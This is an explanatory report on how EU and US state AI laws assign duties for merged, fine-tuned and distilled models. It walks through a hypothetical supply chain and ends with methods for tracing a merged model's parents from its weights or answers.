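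Even if P, Q and R all used Apache, and nobody in the chain charged for anything or restricted any use, M might not be exempt. Each upstream model would be below 10^25 FLOP and could qualify, but the merged model would be above that threshold. M would then lose the exemption unless it persuaded the Commission that the merged model has no systemic risk.

A provider can also lose the exemption without selling the model. The Commission considers a model monetised if people can use it only through the provider's own website and the provider charges for access or shows paid advertisements there. Requiring users to buy support counts too, but optional paid support does not.

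### When an upstream developer excludes the EU

A developer outside the EU can't avoid these duties just by supplying its model elsewhere. If an American developer gives a model to an American company that then offers an app containing it in the EU, the European Commission normally treats the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside AI systems, the company that brings the app to the EU becomes the model's provider.

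If M were American and had excluded the EU in this way, D would become the provider of the merged model by offering its assistant there. D could not rely on *Recital 109* to limit its duties to its own modification, because it would not have modified the model. D would need information about all the training behind the merge, but M would have no duty under the Act to supply it. In the actual example, M is German and supplies its model in the EU, so it can't pass its duties to D this way.

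It is less clear who is responsible if P is the one that excluded the EU. The guidelines address a company that builds the excluded model into a system, but not one that merges it into another model. Read literally, they would make D the provider of P's model. It would make more sense to hold M responsible, or Q if Q offered its fine-tune in the EU first, because that company supplied P's weights there before D built anything. If Q left out P's licence, M and D might not know that P had excluded the EU.

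Tencent's territorial ban is probably a clear exclusion, but Meta's Llama 4 terms probably aren't, because they still allow some sales in the EU. A company that ignored Tencent's exclusion would take on the provider's duties and also breach the licence, because becoming the provider doesn't give it permission to use the model.

### Older and newer parent models

The deadlines can leave M without the documents it is supposed to build on. Suppose P released its base model in March 2025 and M released its merge in June 2026. P has until 2 August 2027 to comply because its model was on the market before 2 August 2025, but M has to comply from the day it releases the merge. For almost fourteen months, M may have to document its changes without P's documentation of the base model.

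The dates can also differ between parent models. A company that joins a 2024 language model to another developer's 2026 speech model could have full documentation for the newer model and none for the older one.

Some gaps may be permanent. The Commission doesn't require developers to retrain models released before August 2025, or make them unlearn data, if this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. If P no longer has some information about its training data, it must disclose and justify this in its copyright policy and summary. M can refer to P's explanation but can't use the same concession for its own later model.

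TNG's R1T2 Chimera shows how uncertain a modifier can be about these rules. TNG released it on 2 July 2025, a month before the cut-off. Hugging Face's copy of the model card recommends that users in the EU assess their compliance with the AI Act or stop using the model after 1 August 2025. The card doesn't state whether TNG considers itself a provider. The Hugging Face card for TNG's earlier merge, *DeepSeek R1T Chimera*, doesn't mention the Act.

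The advice is misdirected on Article 53, because the duties in that article fall on providers, not on everyone who uses a model. It also overstates the urgency, because TNG, if it is the provider, has until August 2027 to comply. The note probably doesn't exclude the EU market, since it lets users continue if they comply, and TNG chose the MIT licence, which has no territorial limits.

TNG is probably not a provider under the one-third criterion, because merging took so little compute. If it is a provider, its free licence and published weights should qualify it for the open-source exemption, unless the model has systemic risk. With the exemption, TNG would need only a copyright policy and a training summary, and both could be very short because it trained nothing.

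### Who has to inform whom

P must give information to companies that want to build its model into an AI system. M is building another model, not a system, so it has no clear right to that information when it needs it. D is building a system, but M has to give it information only if M is a provider. Otherwise nobody has to tell D anything about the merged model, and P's documents describe a different model.

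The Act contains no general duty for modifiers to report to upstream developers. M doesn't have to tell P, Q or R that it has merged their models, that the merge weakened a safeguard or that the wiring advice was wrong. If M's model has systemic risk, M must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but doesn't have to tell P. This is a weakness, because a fault in P's weights could affect every other model built on them. Requiring modifiers to notify the base model's developer of serious faults would be a small burden on modifiers and could help many other users.

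According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model can report its provider for breaching Articles 53 to 55. They must identify themselves and explain why they qualify. D could complain about M if M is a provider. M probably can't use this channel against P unless M also builds a system, and P can't use it against M.

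### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through remote access or its source code, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since 3% exceeds €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, the maximum for a smaller company such as M is €15 million, which could be more than its annual revenue.

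Fines are unlikely to be the first step. The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers of the most advanced models its "first tool of choice", and it may use its formal powers if those discussions are not sufficient (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). In *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, Borak (2026) expected the AI Office to begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security.

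The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are covered, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative if they need one. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, doesn't name the recipients. So far, there is no public sign that the Office has sent a request to a company because it modified or merged other developers' models.

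The Commission can use its powers over models only against their providers, so if M is not a provider, it can't use them to make M hand over its test results or withdraw the merged model. It could order P to withdraw the base model, but that order would not by itself cover copies that M had already merged and sold. National authorities could still act against D's assistant. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that national authorities supervise most AI systems whose makers did not also make the underlying model. A national authority can ask the Commission to obtain information from a model's provider, but that would help it investigate the merge only if the merged model has a provider.

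## High-risk systems built from several models

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to AI systems, not models. A system combines a model with what people need to use it, such as an interface, instructions and filters. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that OpenAI makes both the model GPT and the system ChatGPT, while Microsoft's Copilot is a system that uses OpenAI's model. A company can therefore be the provider of a system without having trained or merged any model.

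A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I. D's repair assistant probably meets neither condition, because repair advice isn't listed in Annex III and the assistant isn't part of the appliance.

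Suppose D also uses M's merged model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells it to employers. This tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. D is the provider because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. It would also be the provider if it used the tool only for its own hiring. D must meet requirements on risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Before selling the tool, D must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the tool meets these requirements. Any duties M has as a model provider are separate.

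### How another company becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act determines when responsibility for a system moves to someone else. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page has the text as amended in July 2026.

| What a company does | Result |
|---|---|
| Puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | It becomes the provider, though a contract can allocate the obligations differently |
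| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | It becomes the provider |
| Gives a system that was not high-risk a new, high-risk purpose | It becomes the provider |

If one of D's customers instructed the repair assistant to rank applicants for technician jobs, the customer would become the provider of a high-risk system, even without changing any model weights. Ordinary office use is harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company whose recruiters rank candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this use gives the assistant a high-risk purpose. If it does, many companies will become providers without realising it.

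When another company takes over as provider, the initial provider no longer has that role for that particular system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider. The July amendment added a list of what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and ways the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

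An initial provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. D could set this condition for its repair assistant. The customer who used it to rank applicants would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to D's documentation.

A provider may not be able to keep a system out of the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an exclusion doesn't count if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The draft also treats a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

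Treating a chat assistant as high-risk because its maker never excluded recruitment could change who is responsible when an employer uses it to rank applicants. The assistant would already be high-risk, so the employer wouldn't be giving it a new high-risk purpose. The maker would therefore remain the provider unless the employer rebranded or substantially modified the assistant.

The software industry group BSA objects to this in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It argues that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use, and that the draft replaces a test of a system's purpose with a test of its capability. The first argument is overstated, because the draft calls for clear and consistent limits in the provider's materials, not technical prevention. The second is stronger, because the draft does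 refer to uses that are feasible given the system's capabilities.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. EU product liability law has its own definition.

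The idea comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. According to Schnurr, a modified product counts as new under the guide if three conditions hold:

- its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased
- someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service

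A change of purpose is often easy to recognise. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, adding attendance records and video analysis that the vendor never assessed. This is likely to be a substantial modification. It would be less clear if the retailer only extended the tool to applicants for other jobs, or retrained it on the past year's applications.

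Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the initial assessment.

### Swapping or merging the model in an assessed system

Replacing the model inside a system doesn't change the system's purpose, so what matters is whether the replacement affects compliance. Suppose D's assessment requires the ranking tool to agree with expert recruiters on at least 90% of shortlisting decisions, and to shortlist men and women at rates that differ by at most 5 percentage points. With M's original merge, the agreement is 92% and the difference is 3 points.

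M then removes R's model to comply with R's licence, and D installs the new merge of P's and Q's models. If agreement rises to 93% but the gap between men and women grows to 8 points, the tool is more accurate overall but exceeds D's limit on bias. The swap is then probably a substantial modification, and a plan for model changes within D's limits would not cover it.

If the gap is only 4 points and D planned for such changes, the swap is not substantial. If D had no plan, the swap is probably still not substantial, because the tool complies as before. But D can find this out only by repeating the tests, so it has good reason to describe likely model changes in its first assessment. Schnurr notes that a provider can choose how broadly to define that assessment, and so how often it must reassess the system.

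This test does not depend on the amount of computing, unlike the one-third criterion for modified models. Even a plain average like M's can substantially modify D's tool, while a heavily retrained model might leave the tool within its limits.

D should compare each new model with both the previous version and the one it originally assessed. If each update widens the gap by half a point, no single update looks important, but five updates widen it from 3 points to 5.5. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require periodic checks of whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would create extra work.

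Who makes the swap also matters:

- If D makes a substantial modification itself, it remains the provider and must carry out a new conformity assessment. The Blue Guide lets it keep earlier tests and documents for anything the change doesn't affect.
- If an employer installs another model and this substantially modifies the tool, the employer becomes the provider.
- If M runs the model remotely and replaces it without telling D, the wording could even make M the provider of D's tool, because Article 25 covers any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. It would make more sense to hold D responsible, since M changed only its own model and may not know D's limits.

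### Written agreements with model suppliers

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool, service or other component used in it must have a written agreement. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment added AI models by name to the list of components.

This duty applies whether or not the supplier is the provider of its model. M must therefore make an agreement with D about the ranking tool even if M's merge is too small a change to make M the model's provider.

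D would want to know which models M merged and in what proportions, how the merge performs for different groups of applicants, and when M plans to change it. In Schnurr's view, D may ask only for what it needs to meet a specific duty, but may ask for more if the component strongly influences the system's risks. M's model produces the ranking, so D could ask for a lot. M can run tests for D, but it can't hand over information it never received about P's, Q's and R's training data.

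| Supplier | Must it make a written agreement with D? |
|---|---|
| M, which sells D the merged model | Yes |
| Developer of a free, open-source program that extracts text from CVs | No |
| P, Q and R, if D uses only M's merge | Probably not |
| Q, if D downloads Q's model directly | Yes, on the wording |
| A web-search service that the tool calls | Yes, on the wording |

P, Q and R probably owe D nothing because D did not put their models into its tool. Schnurr makes a similar argument based on Recital 88, which refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". Schnurr also recommends that each supplier in the chain pass information to its direct customer. For merged models, this can fail at the first step, because M has only public licences from Q and R, and Article 25(4) doesn't require either of them to inform M. Schnurr acknowledges that the provision hardly covers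 exchanges further upstream.

The requirement is hardest to apply when a provider downloads weights from a public site. Suppose D takes Q's model from Hugging Face instead of buying M's. The exception for free and open-source components doesn't apply, because it excludes general-purpose models, but Q may not know that D exists. D could argue that Q's licence is the written agreement, but Apache 2.0 doesn't commit Q to providing information or assistance. The argument would be stronger if Q also published detailed documentation and stated in its terms that it offers nothing more.

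Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Q would then have no duty to D. This limit is practical because a developer can't negotiate with everyone who downloads its model, but it is hard to reconcile with the text. EU legislators expressly excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exception, and that decision would have little effect if free downloads created no duties. The limit would also benefit large suppliers, and Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.

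It would be better to accept a developer's published terms and documentation as the agreement if they contain everything the provider needs to comply. If they don't, the provider should find a supplier willing to sign an agreement, such as a company that hosts the model commercially, or use another model.

Initial providers can avoid their duties under Article 25(2) by excluding high-risk use, but suppliers have no express right to avoid Article 25(4) in the same way. Schnurr argues that they should have one, unless they market their product for such uses or have accepted them. This seems right, because it would be odd to make M help D comply if M's contract forbade use in recruitment and D built the ranking tool anyway.

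### Products that call several unchanged models

D could also build the ranking tool from separate models instead of a combined one. One supplier's model might extract qualifications from CVs, another might transcribe video interviews, and a third might score the applicants. D would still be the provider of the whole tool and would need a written agreement with each supplier.

D couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by presenting the parts as separate systems. Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments* quotes the lawyer Wesley Horion as saying that, under the Commission's draft, components that jointly influence a decision must be assessed as a single system. The law firm Freshfields says this also applies to AI agents.

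The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but under the draft guidelines a system can lose this exemption when another company builds it into a high-risk tool. BSA argues that the system's developer would then have high-risk duties because of someone else's decision. Assessing the parts together is sensible, because an error in the transcript can change an applicant's score, but that doesn't mean the transcription supplier should be responsible for the tool. Article 25 already makes the company that introduces a high-risk use responsible for it, and the final guidelines should make clear that this also applies to components.

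Separate products can also affect each other even if nobody designed them as one system. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital with four high-risk systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk of dying or having major complications after surgery. An anaesthesia system uses that score when it suggests doses, and a ward monitor uses it to set its alarm threshold. A fourth system uses the monitor's results to help allocate beds.

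The vendor of the risk score then recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the monitor uses its more sensitive alarm settings for patients who score at least 10%. An 80-year-old who used to score 12% now scores 9%, so the monitor switches to less sensitive settings. The monitor's vendor tested those settings only on patients whom the old version of the score put below 10%. The monitor may now miss signs that this patient is getting worse, even if the new score is more accurate.

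The update is probably not a substantial modification, because the score's vendor had planned for it. The monitor's vendor changed nothing. Schnurr leaves open who is responsible. The hospital could be the provider of a larger combined system because it connected the four systems, but they support different decisions and may not count as a single system.

The monitor's vendor is best placed to detect the problem. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. But the vendor needs to know about the update, and the Act has no clear procedure for informing it. Article 25(4) may require the two vendors to have an agreement, since one system uses the other's output, but the hospital connected the systems and the vendors may never have dealt with each other. The hospital could solve this with purchase contracts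 that require advance notice of updates, along with old and new scores for a sample of patients.

### Application dates and missing guidelines

The rules for Annex III systems, such as D's ranking tool, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that EU legislators postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

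The Commission's classification guidelines do not appear to be final. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, and the consultation ran until 23 July, according to DLA Piper (2026). BSA was still asking for changes in September. The Commission has also promised separate guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, but neither appears to have been published by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still seeking feedback that month on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

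Systems that were on the market before a cut-off date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although special rules apply to systems for public authorities. The European Commission's draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the draft predates the July amendment. Replacing the model in an older recruitment tool could end any exemption the tool has.

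## Laws on modified models outside the EU

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so M's duties there depend mainly on state law. California and New York regulate the developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Colorado regulates software that influences important decisions about people, regardless of the size of the model it uses.

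### California's vetoed rule on derivatives

California came close to adopting an explicit rule for modified models in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3×10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model, according to *SB 1047*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a later version that added a cost threshold, making the fine-tuner responsible for fine-tunes costing $10 million or more and leaving the original developer responsible for cheaper ones.

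The California Legislature called the second group "covered model derivatives". The term also included copies that someone had changed without fine-tuning or combined with other software. Averaging weights involves no fine-tuning, so the base model's developer would have remained responsible for a merge of two fine-tunes. This would have avoided the gap in the EU guidelines, under which a merged model may have no provider. But the developer would have been responsible for merges it had never seen and could not prevent once it had published the weights.

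The fixed threshold was also stricter for anyone who modified a very large model. If the original took 5×10^26 FLOP to train, a fine-tuner would have become responsible after using 6% of that amount. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at 25% of the original compute, which is closer to the EU's one third.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, whose work led to a narrower bill, SB 53. Legislators limited its heaviest duties to large companies and raised the revenue threshold for those companies from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They did not bring back SB 1047's category of derivatives.

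### How SB 53 counts earlier training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This total includes compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and other significant changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

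Under the rule, a developer that trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and later fine-tunes it with another 2×10^25 clearly has a frontier model. It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks it probably must. If so, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, provided Qwen's training took enough compute. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could be sure.

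But a modifier should probably count only the computing power it used itself. The act's definition of a frontier developer covers someone who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Airbnb did not use the computing power that Alibaba used to train Qwen. Curl's reading is still possible, because the definition refers back to the rule that includes the original training run, but it gives little meaning to the requirement that the developer itself used the computing power.

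Curl warns that under this narrower reading, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities close to the frontier with little oversight. Curl proposes counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exclude Airbnb but not a small company like M, whose whole business is making models from other developers' models.

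Curl expects California's Department of Technology to settle the definition, but under the act the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it accepted public comments until the start of June 2026. The department must consider how easily developers can tell in advance whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. The first criterion is easier to meet if only the modifier's own compute counts, because that is the only figure a modifier always knows.

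### What large and small developers owe

Under SB 53, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Curl describes the law as applying only to companies above this threshold, but it also gives smaller frontier developers some duties.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, including intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers |
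| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large frontier developers |
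| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | Large frontier developers |

The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. Employees of a smaller frontier developer can sue over retaliation, but the act sets no fine if that developer fails to publish its report.

*More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, asks who must report when an unrelated company substantially modifies a frontier model, and warns that the original developer may not know about the change or be able to get the necessary information. This concern seems overstated for the enacted text, because a developer must publish the report when it deploys the modified version itself. If only the modifier deploys that version, the original developer probably doesn't have to report. But if the modifier is not a frontier developer, nobody has to publish a report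 on the modified model.

A separate California law on training data could affect many more people who modify models, because it has no compute or revenue threshold. According to the California Legislature's summary, a developer must post documentation about the data it used for training before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. Like the EU's training summary, this requirement works better for fine-tuning than for merging, because someone who only averages two models has almost nothing to document.

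### New York's abandoned rule on distillation

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally classed a model trained on a frontier model's outputs (a distilled model) as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). The legislature later removed this rule and adopted California's definition (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

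The removal mainly affected large developers that distil their own models, because the original act regulated only developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had a frontier model but no duties under the act.

Under the current definition in both states, a student trained from scratch counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Distillation doesn't modify the teacher, so the teacher's compute doesn't count toward the total. Curl objects that a developer could avoid SB 53 by training a large teacher and releasing only a smaller student with similar abilities. The objection is partly right, because the developer would not have to publish a report on the student. But the teacher is still a frontier model, so a large developer must manage the risks of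 using it internally.

Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute, but accepts that this would be hard to trace. Tracing it would be even harder with several teachers, or with the long chains of dependencies that Adhikesaven and colleagues found. New York's old approach, which depended only on whether the teacher was a frontier model, would be easier to apply than adding up every teacher's compute.

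The remaining differences from California are mostly about enforcement. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also lets the new state office in charge of the act adopt rules, which could clarify how modifiers should count compute. California would need a new statute or a court decision to do the same.

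The New York act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or company was responsible for a catastrophic harm. The developer of a base model could use this to blame a company that merged the model with others. The provision only prevents anyone from reading the act as ruling out that argument, and doesn't make the company that merged the models responsible.

### Modifiers and component makers in Colorado

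Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, treated a company that intentionally and substantially modified an AI system as a developer. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* found similar definitions in other states' bills, especially for changes that create new risks of discrimination. In 2026, before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower act on automated decision-making technology, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date in late November.

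The duty on modifiers survived, but it covers fewer of them. The new act applies to "covered" ADMT, meaning tools that materially influence consequential decisions, such as whether to hire someone. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists three kinds of developer doing business in Colorado:

- a company that develops a covered ADMT or makes one commercially available
- a company that develops a component designed, marketed or contracted for use in a covered ADMT
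- a company that intentionally and substantially modifies an ADMT so that it becomes covered

Under Colorado's law, a substantial modification must be deliberate and must materially change the system. An employer that retrains a hiring tool for its own use does not become a developer under the third category, because the tool was already covered. The same employer could become the provider under the EU's AI Act. If it sold the retrained tool, it would also be a developer in Colorado, under the first category.

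Lowenstein Sandler explains that developers must provide documentation and instructions to the companies that use their technology, and tell them about material updates and substantial modifications. A supplier that replaced the model inside a hiring tool without notice would probably break this rule. The EU leaves such notice mostly to the written agreement between supplier and provider.

According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new act also replaces joint and several liability, under which one company might have to pay everyone's share, with comparative fault, under which each company pays its own. It also limits a developer's liability to uses that the developer intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. This protects upstream developers of general models, who rarely know what others will build with their models.

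The state's attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would get the final rules only shortly before they applied. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw wanted a binding delay of at least twelve months because such a statement does not limit later enforcement.

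### Federal efforts to displace state law

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws and named Colorado's. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge one in court. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that the federal government joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 act. Colorado then repealed and replaced that act, so xAI had to decide whether to challenge the new one.

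Congress could go further by overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

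Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House wording would probably displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate model developers. It covers Colorado's act less clearly, because most of that act concerns how companies use AI in decisions. Under the House wording, someone who merges models could therefore have no state duties for making the merged model but still have duties for supplying it in a hiring tool.

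### The worked example

Suppose M and D also sell their products in California, New York and Colorado. M's merged model draws on 10.5×10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Even if M had to count P's training twice, the total would be only a fifth of that threshold. So M's model is not a frontier model in either state, although the EU presumes that the same model has systemic risk.

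Multiplying the compute of every training run by ten shows how the two states' rules would work closer to the threshold. P then uses 9.0×10^25 FLOP, Q 0.8×10^25 and R 0.7×10^25.

| What M has to count | Total (10^25 FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the compute M used | Close to 0 | No |
| P's training and M's merge | 9.0 | No |
| All training behind Q's model, and M's merge | 9.8 | No |
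| All three training runs, P's once | 10.5 | Yes |
| All training behind each parent, P's twice | 19.5 | Yes |

The first reading fits the definition of a frontier developer best, so P's compute is probably not attributed to M. If a court followed Curl and included the original training, M would stay below the threshold unless the court also added the parents together. The wording gives little support for adding them, because it refers to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, and to modifications that "the developer" applies, whereas Q and R did their own fine-tuning. The EU's guidelines, by contrast, expressly include the compute behind all the weights that go into a merge.

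M's size would matter only if a court added the parent models' training compute. In that case, if M has $10 million in annual revenue, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish a report on the model and report critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a plan for catastrophic risk and would face no civil penalty. If a group with over $500 million in revenue bought M, the duties of a large frontier developer would apply from the following calendar year at the latest, because affiliates' revenue counts.

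The injury to D's customer would not be a reportable incident in either state, even if M's model were a frontier model. Under both laws, catastrophic harm involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under the EU rules, serious harm to one person can be reportable.

Colorado's act does not cover the repair assistant, because advice on wiring is not a consequential decision about the customer. It does cover D's tool for ranking job applicants if employers use it to make decisions about people in Colorado, and D is then a developer under the act. M is also a developer if it designed or marketed its model for such tools, or agreed by contract that D could use it in one. M's revenue and compute do not affect this. P, Q and R are probably not developers, because they offered general models and never dealt with D. M could try to avoid being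 a developer by selling D a general model and excluding its use in hiring, but D would then have to find another model for the ranking tool.

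## How a fault can be traced to one of several models

Liability for an injury often depends on which part of a product was defective. For a combined model, an examiner first has to establish which models went into it, which is fairly easy if the weights are available, and then find out which of them, if any, caused the error. The second step is harder, but for a model made by plain averaging, as M was, it takes only a few small experiments.

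### Comparing weights

Because fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, an examiner can usually recognise the base model in a fine-tune. A common method is to treat each model's weights as a long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.998 between a compressed copy of Mistral-7B and the original, and 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

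Their tool combines this measure with three others and reads only a small sample of each model's weights. They tested it on 13 models with well-documented parents and on 107 pairings of unrelated models. It ranked the right parent first all 13 times and produced no false matches. The test was small, though, and zero false matches in 107 pairings is compatible with a true false-match rate of almost 3%.

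The same sample can reveal the proportions of a merge, if the examiner solves the merging formula for the shares:

θ_M − θ₀ ≈ Σ αᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

The examiner enters the sampled weights of the merged model, the shared base (θ₀) and the candidate parents (θᵢ), and a computer finds the shares αᵢ that fit best. The computer must subtract the base from the other models, because fine-tunes of one base are otherwise too similar to tell apart. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For M's model, it should give ½ for Q and ½ for R with almost nothing left over, unless M changed the model after merging.

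The fit can assign shares only to the candidates the examiner supplies. When Bin Adil and Aamir left another model's true parent off the list, the fit assigned a share of 0.44 to one of that model's grandparents.

Comparing weights can reveal a model's origin even after a lot of further change. *SELF* (2025) reports a measure that still matched Llama 2 with versions fine-tuned on large datasets, some of which an older weight comparison missed. It also recognised pruned versions, which have had some weights removed, and the parents of a merged model. Other methods are less consistent. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that the scores of REEF, which compares the values inside two models as they run, varied considerably between pruned models. Someone can also hide a model's ancestry from direct comparison by reordering its internal units, although the order doesn't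 affect some measures.

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. FuseLLM-7B contains Llama 2's weights but was also distilled from OpenLLaMA and MPT. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity of FuseLLM-7B's weights is 0.9997 with Llama 2, 0.02 with OpenLLaMA and zero with MPT. The paper's measure, which compares attention patterns instead, gave about 0.8 for both OpenLLaMA and MPT. Those scores are evidence of distillation only if unrelated models score clearly lower.

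### Comparing answers

If a company offers only remote access to its model, outsiders have to compare its answers with those of a known model it may be based on. Shared correct answers prove little, because any two good models have many in common. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) therefore looks for multiple-choice questions that the known model gets wrong in an unusual way, then puts them to the suspect model. On 40 such questions, a fine-tune of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base 39 times, while an unrelated Qwen model did so 10 times.

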